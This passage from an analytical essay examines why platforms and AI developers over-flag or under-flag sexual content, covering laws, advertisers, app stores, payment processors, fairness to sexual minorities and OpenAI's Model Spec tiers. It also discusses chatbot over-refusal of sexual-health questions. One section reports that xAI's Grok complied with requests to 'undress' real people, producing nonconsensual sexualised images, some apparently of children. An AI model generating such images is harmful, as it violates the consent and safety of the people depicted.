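The danger was probably smaller than that reaction implied. A civil claimant has to show that the service had actual knowledge, which is difficult. Bloomberg Law's *Omegle Shakes Child Sex Trafficking Claims in Eleventh Circuit* (2024) reports that parents who said their daughter had been sexually abused through Omegle, a video-chat site, lost on this point. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once. But Craigslist had to decide before any of this was known, and a ruinous lawsuit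 can be worth avoiding even when it is unlikely. Under a knowledge standard, a company can also reduce its risk in two opposite ways, by not looking at the ads or by banning the whole category. Carefully reviewing individual ads is riskier, because a reviewer who approves a trafficking ad may have given the company the knowledge that a claimant needs to prove.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

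The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) creates the clearest imbalance. It covers real or AI-generated intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. That person can ask a platform to remove the image by supplying a signature, contact details, the image's location and a short statement of their good-faith belief that they did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

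A platform that fails to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). If it removes a lawful picture by mistake, it is not liable as long as it acted in good faith and on facts that made unlawful publication apparent. The act gives the person who posted the picture no way to object. American copyright law, which has a similar system of notices and removals, lets the uploader send a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly lie in a notice liable for damages.

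Supporters can defend the difference with the point about reversibility from the child-safety argument, because a victim who had to win a dispute with the uploader before the content was removed would often win too late. That justifies quick removal, but it doesn't explain why the uploader can't object afterwards.

The week before the FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, it wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. On 20 May it announced warnings to a dozen websites. According to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), the FTC's chairman asked platforms to explain any refusal to whoever requested the removal. The act doesn't require them to explain a removal to the person who posted the picture. The chairman also asked platforms to consider making digital fingerprints of removed images and sharing them with NCMEC and StopNCII.org,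 a service that helps victims block intimate images. Sharing fingerprints would stop real abuse from reappearing, but it could also cause a picture removed by mistake from one site to be removed from others.

The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes that the act encourages platforms to remove content somewhat aggressively. The strength of that incentive depends on enforcement. Suppose that a wrong removal costs a platform $5 in lost goodwill. If the FTC imposed the full penalty every time a platform wrongly refused a request, the platform should remove any picture with more than about a 0.009% chance of being covered by the act. If only one wrong refusal in 1,000 led to a penalty, the average penalty per wrong refusal would be about $53 and the threshold would be 8.6%. In both cases the platform would remove pictures that are probably lawful, but in the second it could refuse requests that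 were obviously false.

### British and European rules

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 and the EU's Digital Services Act hold companies responsible for wrong flags as well as for content they miss, though not equally. The table compares these laws with the American ones and gives maximum amounts.

| Law | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to report CSAM | $1 million, if the company knew and willfully failed to report | None, unless malicious or reckless |
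| FOSTA | Lawsuits and state prosecutions, if the company knew | None, if in good faith |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | $53,088 per violation | None, if in good faith |
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for inadequate systems | Handling complaints, with the same maximum for neglecting this duty |
| EU Digital Services Act | Liability for illegal material the company knows of, and 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching its duties | Giving reasons and hearing appeals, with the same 6% maximum for failing to do so |

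Britain fines companies for inadequate systems, so a single missed image need not lead to a fine. For a company with £10 billion in revenue, the maximum is £1 billion. Actual fines have been far smaller. In December 2025, for example, the regulator, Ofcom, fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. Under the act, companies need "reasonable grounds to infer" that something is illegal before treating it as illegal. That is a lower standard than proof, and a cautious company could read it as permission to remove much that a court would find lawful. Companies must also have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and let them complain about removals. But Parliament didn't say how many lawful posts a company may remove before it has shown too little regard, which makes this duty harder to enforce than the duty to deal with illegal content.

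The EU's rules are more specific. When a platform restricts a post as illegal or against its rules, it must give the user its reasons and say whether it used automation. Larger platforms must also run a free complaints system in which a person takes part in each decision, and they must restore the post if the complaint shows they were wrong. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, which partly provides the candour about error rates that Douek wanted.

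These duties raise the cost of wrong flags, because appeals take up staff time and more wrong flags usually lead to more appeals. They are still a fairly weak restraint on over-flagging. A platform has largely complied if it sends standard explanations and corrects the mistakes people complain about, however many others it made. It can also write broad rules. If it bans all nudity, removing the self-examination picture follows the rule, so an appeal cannot easily reverse it. The duties also concern what users post. A chatbot that refuses to answer a question about sexual health has not removed anything the user posted, so its developer will generally owe no statement of reasons or appeal.

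### Advertisers who can go elsewhere

Advertisers use brand-safety services to keep their ads off unsuitable pages. Some use lists of blocked words, while newer ones use AI to rate each page for topics such as violence, sex and drugs. An advertiser that wrongly avoids a page loses almost nothing, because it can buy space on another page at a similar price. The publisher loses the income. An advertiser whose ad appears beside something offensive may have to deal with angry customers. In 2017, AT&T, Pepsi and Verizon pulled their ads from YouTube after they ran beside extremist or otherwise inappropriate videos.

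*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared how three leading services, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle, rated articles on popular news sites. Of the 3,219 articles with ratings, at least one service had rated 44% unsafe. When two services had rated the same article, they disagreed about 23% of the time. When all three had rated it, at least one differed from the others 42% of the time, although that figure comes from just 89 articles, all from Forbes.

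"Unsafe" covers much more than sex in these results. Integral Ad Science has 29 categories, including pollution and natural disasters, and Oracle has ten, so some disagreement was inevitable. Advertisers can also ignore categories they don't care about, so not all of the 44% were losing money. But the services disagreed within categories too. Oracle and Integral Ad Science could be compared on "adult" content, and they disagreed about 14 of the 23 articles that at least one of them put in that category. The sample is small, but it suggests that a publisher can't easily tell what will count as sexual. Integral Ad Science also rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs, and the researchers could find no reason for it.

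The disagreement encourages anyone who depends on many advertisers to over-flag. Suppose each of three services wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages and their mistakes are independent. A publisher that wants to satisfy all three must avoid about 14% of harmless pages. A social network that sells advertising is in the same position, and may find it simpler to keep doubtful posts away from advertisements, or off the site, than to predict which services will flag them.

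Smith and colleagues cite an industry estimate that overcautious word-blocking cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, when they earned $12 billion from digital advertising. CHEQ, which produced the estimate, sells ad-verification software and so stood to gain from a high figure. The evidence on how much advertisers lose when a filter misses unsafe content is mixed. The studies Smith and colleagues review include one that found advertisements were no less effective when they ran before "unsafe" YouTube videos, and others that found damage to the brand. Advertisers may be paying to avoid a harm that is often small. This makes little difference to a platform, which loses the money if advertisers leave, whether or not they had good reason to.

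### App stores and payment companies

App stores and payment companies have more power over a platform than any one advertiser does, because the platform usually can't replace them. Apple's App Store rules bar overtly sexual material and apps that people mainly use for pornography. In November 2018, Apple removed the blogging platform Tumblr from the store after CSAM got past Tumblr's filters. The following month, Tumblr banned nearly all adult content, including lawful photographs and videos of sex and most nudity, and used an automated classifier to find it.

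The missed images were CSAM, which Tumblr had always prohibited, but the new rule covered a far larger category of lawful material. Banning both made it less important for Tumblr's filter to tell abuse images from lawful pornography. A narrower ban would have required the filter to make that distinction, and one more failure could have kept the app off iPhones.

The decision hurt Tumblr as well. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that monthly visits fell from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019, a drop of 29%. Verizon, Tumblr's owner, sold it later in 2019 to Automattic, reportedly for less than $3 million. Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013, but most of that value had disappeared well before the ban. Tumblr might have lost even more users by staying out of the App Store, so the fall in visits doesn't prove that the ban was a business mistake. It does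 show that a company can lose much of its traffic by over-flagging when the flagged material is a large part of what attracts its users.

The New York City Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's anti-discrimination law, later investigated whether Tumblr's ban had fallen disproportionately on LGBTQ users. In a settlement that became public in February 2022, Tumblr agreed to revise its appeals process, train its moderators on diversity, review thousands of old cases and hire an expert to look for bias in its algorithms. A company would still have good reason to fear Apple more, because Apple's penalty took effect immediately and affected every iPhone user, while the city's took more than three years and mainly required better procedures. Later in 2022, Tumblr again allowed nudity, but not depictions of sexual acts. Automattic's chief executive named the app stores and credit-card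 companies among the reasons Tumblr could not return to its old policy.

Payment companies put pressure on shops through a chain of contracts. A card network such as Mastercard sets rules for banks, the banks pass them on to payment processors, and the processors apply them to shops. In July 2025, Valve removed some adult games from its store, Steam, after the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. Valve also banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. The smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them, and began restoring the free ones about a week later.

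Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both accounts may be true, because a bank may interpret a card network's vague rule cautiously, a processor may add its own margin of safety, and the shop may then remove games that the network would have accepted. If itch.io had lost its processors, payments to all its developers would have stopped, including those who made games for children. Hiding several thousand harmless games for a few weeks was a rational way to avoid that loss, though it harmed the developers of those games.

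### Grok and the cost of flagging too little

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to "undress" people in photographs. Grok complied in many cases and posted the results publicly. Most of the images showed women in bikinis or underwear, often real people who had not consented (Shrivastava, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which seemed to depict children.

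xAI's approach had been permissive by choice, so a badly set threshold was only part of the problem. Musk took part in the trend himself, asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and Techdirt reports that he called the result "perfect". As criticism grew, he said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

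By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Ofcom began a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Two weeks later, the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6%.

The legal consequences continued through the summer. According to Techdirt, police arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X had reported them to NCMEC. People sued xAI over images of them that users had altered, and in July xAI sued a user. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI asked a court to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt condemns such apps and Grok's part in the episode, but considers the law far too broad. If that is right, xAI's under-flagging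 has also led to a law that could make other developers block lawful images.

An AI developer has more to fear from a miss than a social network does. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that someone else provides, but it counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information as a provider. A company whose model drew a picture will find it hard to argue that the picture was entirely the user's. A refusal, by contrast, disappoints the user, who may try a different prompt. Shrivastava speculates that OpenAI delayed adult mode partly to avoid a similar scandal, but OpenAI gave other reasons.

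The episode also shows a problem with applying the formula to a company's own costs, which depend heavily on publicity and only loosely on the harm to the person in the picture. The formula gives every miss the same average cost, but the first few thousand images may have cost xAI almost nothing, and the cost rose steeply once journalists and regulators noticed the trend. Grok's images were easy to notice because they appeared in public replies. If a chatbot had made the same images in private conversations, the company might have escaped investigation, even though the people shown might have suffered just as much once someone shared them.

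### When the company's costs differ from everyone's

These reasons explain why a sensible manager might over-flag, even one who regretted the effect on the charity. They would also justify over-flagging if the company's losses from a miss and a wrong flag were in the same ratio as the total harm from each, even if the amounts differed. Suppose that a miss does 1,000 units of harm in total and a wrong flag does 20. The right threshold is 20/1,020, or about 2%. A company that bears a twentieth of the harm from each error counts 50 for a miss and 1 for a wrong flag. Its threshold is 1/51, which is the same, so it makes the right decision even though it ignores most of the harm from both errors.

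Now suppose that Congress, rightly concerned about victims, makes the company pay the full 1,000 for every miss but leaves its cost for a wrong flag at 1. The company's threshold falls to about 0.1%, and it starts to flag items that society would be better off leaving up. Lawyers call this collateral censorship, when an intermediary removes lawful speech because it fears liability for what its users say. The company now takes full account of the harm to victims but still not of the harm from wrong flags, so its threshold moves further from the right one. To correct this, lawmakers would have to make the company bear the full cost of wrong flags too, or accept a smaller penalty for misses.

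## The case that over-flagging moves harm onto sexual minorities and health information seekers

Critics of over-flagging argue that a company that suffers heavily for misses and hardly at all for wrong flags may set its threshold too low for society as a whole. They also argue that wrong flags fall more heavily on sexual minorities and on people who publish or look for health information, and that this is unfair even if the filter does more good than harm overall. The claim about unfairness is a moral one, so it needs a different kind of defence from the other two.

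### Who pays for a wrong flag

Most of the harm from removing the self-examination picture falls on the charity and its audience rather than on the intermediary that removes it. Wu's *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) builds on articles by Michael Meyerson (1995) and Jack Balkin (1999) to explain why collateral censorship differs from ordinary caution about the law. An intermediary suppresses more than the speaker would have, because it doesn't share the speaker's benefits from the speech and may face risks that the speaker doesn't. If the only problem were that people keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit, lawmakers could solve it by narrowing the liability.

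Suppose a post has a 2% chance of causing a lawsuit that would cost 1,000 units, for an expected cost of 20. A charity that values the post at 100 would publish it on its own website. A platform that earns 1 unit from the same post would remove it, even though the law treats the two alike. Wu's own example is a message board that fears defamation suits, so it blocks an accurate report of corporate wrongdoing along with an invented rumour.

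Wu was writing before chatbots, but the gap in incentives is at least as wide for an AI developer. If a woman asks a chatbot about sex after a hysterectomy, she gets nearly all the benefit of the answer, while the developer earns a fraction of a subscription fee. Wu thinks courts should focus more on whether a company has a speaker's incentives than on who composed the words. By that test, the developer arguably resembles a message board more than an author.

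The usual remedy for collateral censorship is legal immunity, such as Section 230's, which removes the legal motive for suppressing lawful posts. Immunity does not remove commercial motives. Tumblr had Section 230's protection when it banned nudity shortly after Apple removed its app. Critics of such bans therefore rely on the broader idea of external cost, which applies whether a company fears lawsuits or losing advertisers.

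Users have few ways to hold a company responsible for wrongly removing their posts. The First Amendment restrains governments, and most platforms are private. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) expects that when the interests of platforms and users conflict, the amendment will mostly help the platforms, which can invoke it against laws meant to protect users' speech. Balkin also observes that platforms increasingly manage speech in bulk, much as a public health department manages disease. The threshold formula fits this approach because under it a wrongly removed post adds to an error rate but gives its author no particular claim on the company.

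Over-flagging also harms some people who posted nothing. Griffin (2024), in *The Heteronormative Male Gaze*, interviewed 12 queer Instagram users in Berlin and found that moderation affected them through their friends and communities as well as through their own posts. (Queer here covers gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people and others outside conventional norms of sex and gender.) The participants were mostly young, white and English-speaking, so their experience may not be typical, even for Berlin. But if they are right, counting removed posts understates the harm.

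### How one threshold can burden groups differently

In the invented example below, a platform applies the same threshold to everyone. All one million posts are permitted, so every flag is wrong.

| | Permitted posts | Share flagged | Wrong flags | Share of all wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority users | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 36% |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 64% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 14,000 | 100% |

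Minority users write 10% of the posts but receive about 36% of the wrong flags. The company can truthfully report an overall false positive rate of 1.4%, but that figure alone doesn't show the gap.

A gap like this can arise even if the filter's scores are accurate for both groups. Suppose the platform hosts a sexual health forum, many of whose users are gay or transgender. One in ten posts there scores 0.2, because people are discussing bodies and sex, compared with one in a hundred elsewhere. All other posts score close to zero. The filter is calibrated, so one in five posts that score 0.2 is prohibited, both on the forum and elsewhere. If the platform flags every post that scores above 0.1, it wrongly flags about 8% of the forum's permitted posts and 0.8% of permitted posts elsewhere.

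A gap can also arise because the platform judges similar material differently. In *Disorderly Content*, Waldman (2022) recounts how the band Unsung Lilly tried to advertise on Facebook with a photograph of two women touching foreheads. Facebook rejected it as "sexually explicit", then approved the same advertisement with a man and a woman in that pose. One pair of advertisements can't establish how often this happens, and the size of the gaps on real platforms is disputed.

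Lowering the threshold doesn't always distribute wrong flags more unequally. In the table, a filter that flagged everything would give minority users 10% of the wrong flags, the same as their share of posts. But they would lose all 100,000 of their posts instead of 5,000, so a group's share of the wrong flags should be considered together with the number of posts the group loses.

### Why the distribution might matter morally

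The threshold formula counts wrong flags regardless of who receives them. Suppose a second filter catches as much prohibited material as the first and also makes 14,000 wrong flags, but spreads them evenly across users, so that minority users get 1,400 and everyone else gets 12,600. The two filters are equally good under the formula. Critics think the second is better, because a benefit everyone shares doesn't justify concentrating the resulting harm on a group that is already worse off than most.

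The group's disadvantage matters partly because its members may find it harder to replace the material a platform hides. Waldman cites earlier research on how the internet let gay people who could not be open at home meet one another and explore their sexuality out of reach of hostile communities. A teenager in a hostile town loses more when a platform hides such material than someone with an accepting family and a gay bar nearby. People who already face discrimination elsewhere are also less able to bear a further loss for the general good. Both reasons apply even if no one at the company is prejudiced.

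Like the child-safety argument, the principle gives a direction but no number. One way to set the number is to count a wrong flag on a minority user as more than one unit of harm. If it counts as two, the uneven filter does 19,000 units of harm and the even one 15,400. Someone who accepts that weight should prefer the even filter as long as it makes fewer than about 17,300 wrong flags in total, since they would accept two more wrong flags on other users to spare minority users one. Refusing any increase in total wrong flags amounts to a weight of one, which is the ordinary formula. A critic who would accept any increase, however large, gives fairness the same absolute priority that some defenders give child safety, and has the same difficulty explaining where to stop.

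### The comparison with vice policing

Waldman's own argument is historical. From the 1930s to the 1960s, American police used laws against disorderly conduct, lewdness and vagrancy to arrest gay people and close the bars that served them. New York police arrested men for walking together or for speaking into each other's ears. The laws didn't mention homosexuality, but they were so vague that an officer could apply them to almost anything.

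City officials defended this policing on grounds of business and child protection, and platforms now use both to justify removing sexual content. New York shut gay bars before the 1939 World's Fair, when it expected a rush of tourists, and decades later YouTube stopped paying for a series of lesbian sex education videos because they were "not suitable for all advertisers". Instagram cited the protection of children when it removed sex education posts.

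Waldman also finds similarities between how vice squads and platforms enforce rules. TikTok's rules prohibited "erotic kissing" without explaining how it differed from other kissing. Police told courts that they needed no expertise to recognise a homosexual, and platforms leave most judgements about sexual content to outsourced workers with little relevant training. Platforms also rely on users to report posts that offend them, much as vice squads relied on tips from neighbours and bar owners.

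Waldman concludes from this that companies' systems are mostly working as designed when they remove queer material, even though nobody designed them to be hostile to queer people. Companies apologise for individual removals as mistakes, but if he is right, calling each one an error makes the system look sounder than it is.

Waldman warns against making too much of the comparison. A deleted photograph is far less serious than an arrest. But people whom the police arrested could sometimes win in court, which is rarely possible for people whose posts a platform removes. Waldman also accepts that keeping explicit material from children and protecting women from online abuse are legitimate aims. Officials have used child protection as a cover for prejudice in the past, but a company that cites it today may be sincere and may also be right. Most of the evidence about platforms consists of individual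 cases and users' own testimony because, Waldman says, the companies won't share the data needed for a statistical study.

His argument also implies that a more accurate filter can do more harm to sexual minorities. The threshold formula takes the definition of prohibited content as given. If a rule treats a kiss between two men as sexual but not a kiss between a man and a woman, a more accurate filter will remove more pictures of men kissing.

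### Wrong flags and unequal rules

Griffin distinguishes inequality that comes from biased enforcement, as when moderators or software treat similar posts differently, from inequality that comes from the rules themselves. The second kind would remain even if a platform applied its rules with perfect consistency, because the rules burden some people more than others. When a platform removes a post that an unequal rule prohibits, the flag is correct, so it won't appear in any count of errors.

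A case at Meta, which owns Instagram, involved both problems. In 2021 and 2022, Instagram removed two posts in which a pair of transgender and nonbinary users were raising money for top surgery, an operation to change the shape of the chest. Both posts showed bare chests with the nipples covered. Instagram said they broke its rule against sexual solicitation, probably because they combined breasts with a link to a fundraising page. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, ruled that Meta had misapplied its own rules, which permitted the posts.

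But Meta's nudity rule also banned most pictures of "female nipples" and not men's. If one of the users had posted a picture unrelated to surgery with their nipples uncovered, a moderator who took the chest for a woman's could have correctly removed it under the rule. The user, who is not a woman, would have lost a picture that a man could post.

The Board received 130 public comments and published 84. In *Misgendered During Moderation*, Mayworm, Albert and Haimson (2024) analysed 83 of the published comments, excluding one that two of them had submitted. Twenty-seven came from people who said they were transgender or from groups that represent transgender people, and another 42 seemed to be written from a transgender person's experience. Five were hostile to transgender people. Most of the others agreed that the nudity rule treated transgender users badly but disagreed about the remedy.

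- Some wanted Meta to clarify the rule and give moderators examples of permitted pictures. This could have prevented the two wrong flags, but it would leave the different treatment of men's and women's chests in place.
- Others wanted neutral wording, such as "developed breast tissue" in place of "female breasts". Meta would then no longer have to guess anyone's gender, but it could go on removing most of the same pictures. One commenter who called the existing language disrespectful still wanted content warnings on them.
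- A third group wanted the same treatment for every chest. One of them wrote that Meta should "ban images of all chests or allow images of all chests". Either would be equal, but a ban would remove far more pictures than the existing rule does.

Commenters repeatedly raised health information. ACON, an Australian HIV organisation for LGBTQ people, wrote that Meta often targeted its prevention posts for removal as nudity or sexual solicitation, although they contained neither. It said it had to "manipulate the language" of its messages to keep them online. If that account is accurate, even the posts that stay up may be harder to understand, and a count of removals would not include that harm. Another commenter said that people who documented their surgery online gave others recovery information they could not find elsewhere.

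The commenters chose to write in, most were from North America, and many had personal grievances. Their comments are good evidence of how moderation can hurt people and which remedies the commenters want, but not of how often that harm happens or whether other users fare better.

In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) asked queer people to examine AI systems at a machine-learning conference in 2025. Sixteen took part, and four of them spent 30 minutes on an imaginary filter that removed "sexually explicit" images from social media. They classified possible harms with a scheme that researchers had developed for risks to children online. The four decided that the most consequential stage came before the filter was trained, when someone defined "sexually explicit" according to particular norms. They also expected creators to censor themselves to avoid removal, which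 would make the filter look less restrictive than it was.

This exercise measured no error rates and tested no real product, so it can't establish that filters are biased. The description given to participants already mentioned documented disparities affecting queer creators, and the organisers acknowledge that their worksheets may have steered the groups toward similar answers. The exercise is useful for its point about definitions, which anyone can check against a platform's written rules.

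The distinction limits what a higher threshold can do. Raising it from 1% to 50% would probably spare many of ACON's posts, if the filter removes them on uncertain scores. It would do little for an uncovered nipple that the filter detects with near certainty. Vague rules are an intermediate case, because without a clear standard for what makes a kiss erotic, nobody can tell whether removing one was an error.

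### Victims are outside the company's accounts too

Much of the harm from misses also falls on third parties. Wu notes that some scholars criticise Section 230 because it lets a message board ignore plainly unlawful posts and leaves the victims to bear the harm. The figures below are invented.

| Whose costs | Wrong flag | Miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Everyone's, if a miss does moderate harm | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
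| Everyone's, if a miss does severe harm | 10 | 4,000 | 0.25% |

The company bears a tenth of the harm from a wrong flag. If a miss does moderate harm, the company bears a fifth of that harm, so its threshold is half what it should be and the critics are right that it flags too much. If a miss does severe harm, the company bears only a twentieth of it, so its threshold is twice what it should be and it ought to flag more. The critics therefore have to show that a company bears a larger share of the harm from misses than of the harm from wrong flags.

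They can probably show this for lawful material. A missed picture of a bare breast does little harm to anyone, but an app store or advertiser can penalize the platform heavily for it, and the platform's loss may exceed the total harm. For CSAM the imbalance may well be reversed. A child's suffering can far exceed anything the company loses, and American law doesn't fine a company for abuse images it never detected. Counting harm to people outside the company could then justify flagging more.

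### When the same people need protection

Sexual minorities are also among the targets of the abuse that filters catch. Suppose a more aggressive setting wrongly flags another 4,000 posts by minority users but also stops 50 intimate images of them that others posted without their consent. That is 80 wrong flags for each image, and many in the group might accept that trade-off. Critics who count only the wrong flags would be leaving out the group's interest in stopping this abuse.

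One reply is that wrongful flags and missed abuse may come from different filters. Griffin, drawing on earlier research, says that platforms systematically overlook hate speech and harassment aimed at marginalised users. A filter that detects nudity won't stop threats or insults, so a group can have its content wrongly flagged and still lack the protection it most needs.

Abusers can also exploit over-flagging. Waldman describes conservative groups that organised mass reports of pro-queer groups on Facebook, and Mayworm and colleagues cite research finding that transgender users are especially likely to face deliberately false reports. False reports become more useful to abusers when a platform acts on reports more readily. This objection applies to flags that start with users' complaints, and much less to a classifier that scans every image.

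The benefits and burdens may also fall on different members of the group. A transgender man who loses his fundraiser to a filter does not benefit when it protects someone else. Pranav and colleagues point out that some of the children platforms want to protect are gay or transgender. A filter that shields these children from pornography may also cut them off from advice and company.

### Whether unequal effects are unequal treatment

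A defender can answer the charge of unfairness by saying that the platform treats everyone alike. It applied the same rule and threshold on the sexual health forum as elsewhere, and every flagged post had the same 20% chance of breaking the rule. Without a better filter, the platform could lower the forum's false positive rate only by leaving up posts that it would remove from anyone else. Doing the same for minority users sitewide would require identifying which users are gay or transgender, which many of them would find worse than an occasional wrong flag.

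Waldman's history is one reply to the objection that the rules apply to everyone, since the vagrancy laws also did on paper. Some of the rules are not neutral even on paper. Meta's rule about female nipples, for example, explicitly distinguishes by sex. The New York City Commission on Human Rights evidently thought effects mattered, since it investigated whether Tumblr's ban had disproportionately affected LGBTQ users.

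Equal scores can also hide unequal treatment in the labelling of training data. Another group in the audit by Pranav and colleagues worried that labellers unfamiliar with queer culture would mark drag performances or queer health discussions as harmful while passing similar heterosexual material. A filter trained on those labels would learn the same bias. Checking its calibration against more labels of the same kind would not reveal it, because the labels would be wrong in the same direction as the scores. The 20% that seemed to prove equal treatment would then partly reflect the labellers' attitudes.

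If the labels are sound, though, narrowing the gap means missing more prohibited posts. Suppose 10,000 of the forum's 100,000 posts score 0.2. Leaving those up would spare 8,000 permitted posts and miss 2,000 prohibited ones. A threshold of 10% implies that a miss is as bad as nine wrong flags, so by the platform's own weighting the change would prevent 8,000 units of harm and cause 18,000. To justify it by fairness alone, the platform would have to count each wrong flag on the forum at least 2.25 times as heavily as one elsewhere. That is hard to defend if the 2,000 posts are abuse images. If they are lawful pictures of adults, few people would say that missing one is as bad as nine wrong flags, and the change might be justified without any extra weight.

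## The intermediate view: different thresholds for different content and different responses

Whether a platform should leave up the sexual health forum's doubtful posts depends on whether it risks missing abuse images or only lawful pictures of adults. Supporters of the intermediate view accept that missing an abuse image is vastly worse than a wrong flag, but they deny that this settles how a company should treat pornography, let alone breast checks. They also hold that each response needs its own threshold, because a mistaken warning label does much less damage than a mistaken report to the police.

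### Borrowed cost ratios

The cost ratios below are invented. In the last row, a miss might be a photograph of surgery posted without the warning the platform requires.

| Kind of material | Cost of a miss, in wrong flags | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Lawful adult material that the platform bans | 1 | 50% |
| Health and identity material | 0.25 | 80% |

Suppose the platform scores the charity's self-examination picture separately for CSAM and for pornography, and the scores are one in a million and 20%. Both are below their thresholds, so the picture stays up. Now suppose the platform merges everything into one "sexual" category with a single score. The picture still scores about 20%. But the merged score doesn't show which items are the possible abuse images, so the platform can't set the merged threshold above 0.001% if it wants to keep flagging everything it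 used to flag as possible CSAM. The picture's score is now 20,000 times the threshold, so it gets flagged. The platform is applying the lowest of its three thresholds, which is based on the cost ratio for CSAM, to a picture that almost certainly isn't CSAM.

This is a mistake even for someone who accepts the figure of 100,000. Leaving the picture up has an expected cost of 0.3 units, 0.1 for the chance that it is CSAM and 0.2 for the chance that it is pornography. Removing it costs about 0.8, so a company that kept the two probabilities separate would leave it up. Using an average cost ratio for the merged category doesn't solve the problem. The average in the earlier example gave a threshold of 8%, which would remove this picture but leave up an image with a 5% chance of being CSAM.

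A company can apply one kind of content's ratio of error costs to another kind through a written policy as well as through a classifier. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that the company will "default to removing sexual imagery to prevent non-consensual or underage content" from spreading. Meta therefore removes pictures of adults having sex partly because it is concerned about pictures of children and of people who never agreed to publication. It makes exceptions when the purpose is clearly protest, education or medicine.

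Meta's default may still be right, because a picture often doesn't reveal whether the people in it consented. Suppose one explicit picture in 1,000 shows someone who didn't consent, and missing it is as bad as 10,000 wrong flags. Then the expected harm of leaving up a typical explicit picture equals 10 wrong flags, and that of removing it equals about one. If the figure is one in 100,000, the expected harm of leaving it up is only a tenth of a wrong flag, and this argument no longer supports removal. Borrowing the case for removal from a graver harm is legitimate to the extent that the adult material carries the risk of that harm, and a picture of a breast check from a known charity carries hardly any.

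### OpenAI's separate tiers

OpenAI has written the separation into its rules for AI models. A February 2025 revision made sexual content involving minors the only content prohibited outright. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data are "restricted", while erotica and gore are "sensitive". The tiers also distinguish between acts. A model may translate or summarise an erotic story that the user supplies, but not sexual content about minors.

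The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) classes erotica as "sensitive" content and bars models from writing it except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. Neither users nor outside developers can switch the rule off. If someone asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write one with plenty of tension and no explicit detail. If someone asks what happens during vaginal intercourse, the model should explain, and the document marks a refusal as a violation. OpenAI thus treats at least some refusals as errors rather than harmless caution.

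The tiers overlap in practice because OpenAI also prohibits exposing minors to sexual content. If a user might be a minor, a sexual story about two adults is also a child-safety matter. Age prediction is meant to solve this problem.

OpenAI's models may be stricter than its rules, but the evidence is thin. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that the models were following the rules better than before, with "significant room for growth". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) said that released models still didn't fully reflect the document. Training can lag behind a new rule or teach something unintended. The Model Spec also covers only the model, not the monitoring and enforcement around it. The models therefore depart from the rules, but neither publication shows whether they refuse too often or too rarely.

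Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, points out that ChatGPT's restrictions began to loosen only eight months after the rules did. But the rules still required models to refuse most explicit erotica, so ChatGPT was mostly following them when it refused to write it. Counting how often ChatGPT refuses questions like the one about intercourse would provide better evidence.

### A threshold for each action

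A platform has options besides removing an item or leaving it alone. Suppose a prohibited item does 100 units of harm if the platform does nothing. The other figures in the table are also invented. A ban prevents more than 100 units of harm because it also stops the user's later posts.

| Action | Harm prevented if the item is prohibited | Harm done if it is permitted | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the next milder action above |
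|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 60 | 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Removal | 100 | 20 | 17% | 32% |
| Account ban | 120 | 500 | 81% | 96% |

The last column applies the threshold formula to the difference between two actions. Removing an item instead of labelling it prevents 40 more units of harm if the item is prohibited and causes 19 more if it is permitted. Removal is therefore better when the probability that the item is prohibited is above 19/(19 + 40), or 32%.

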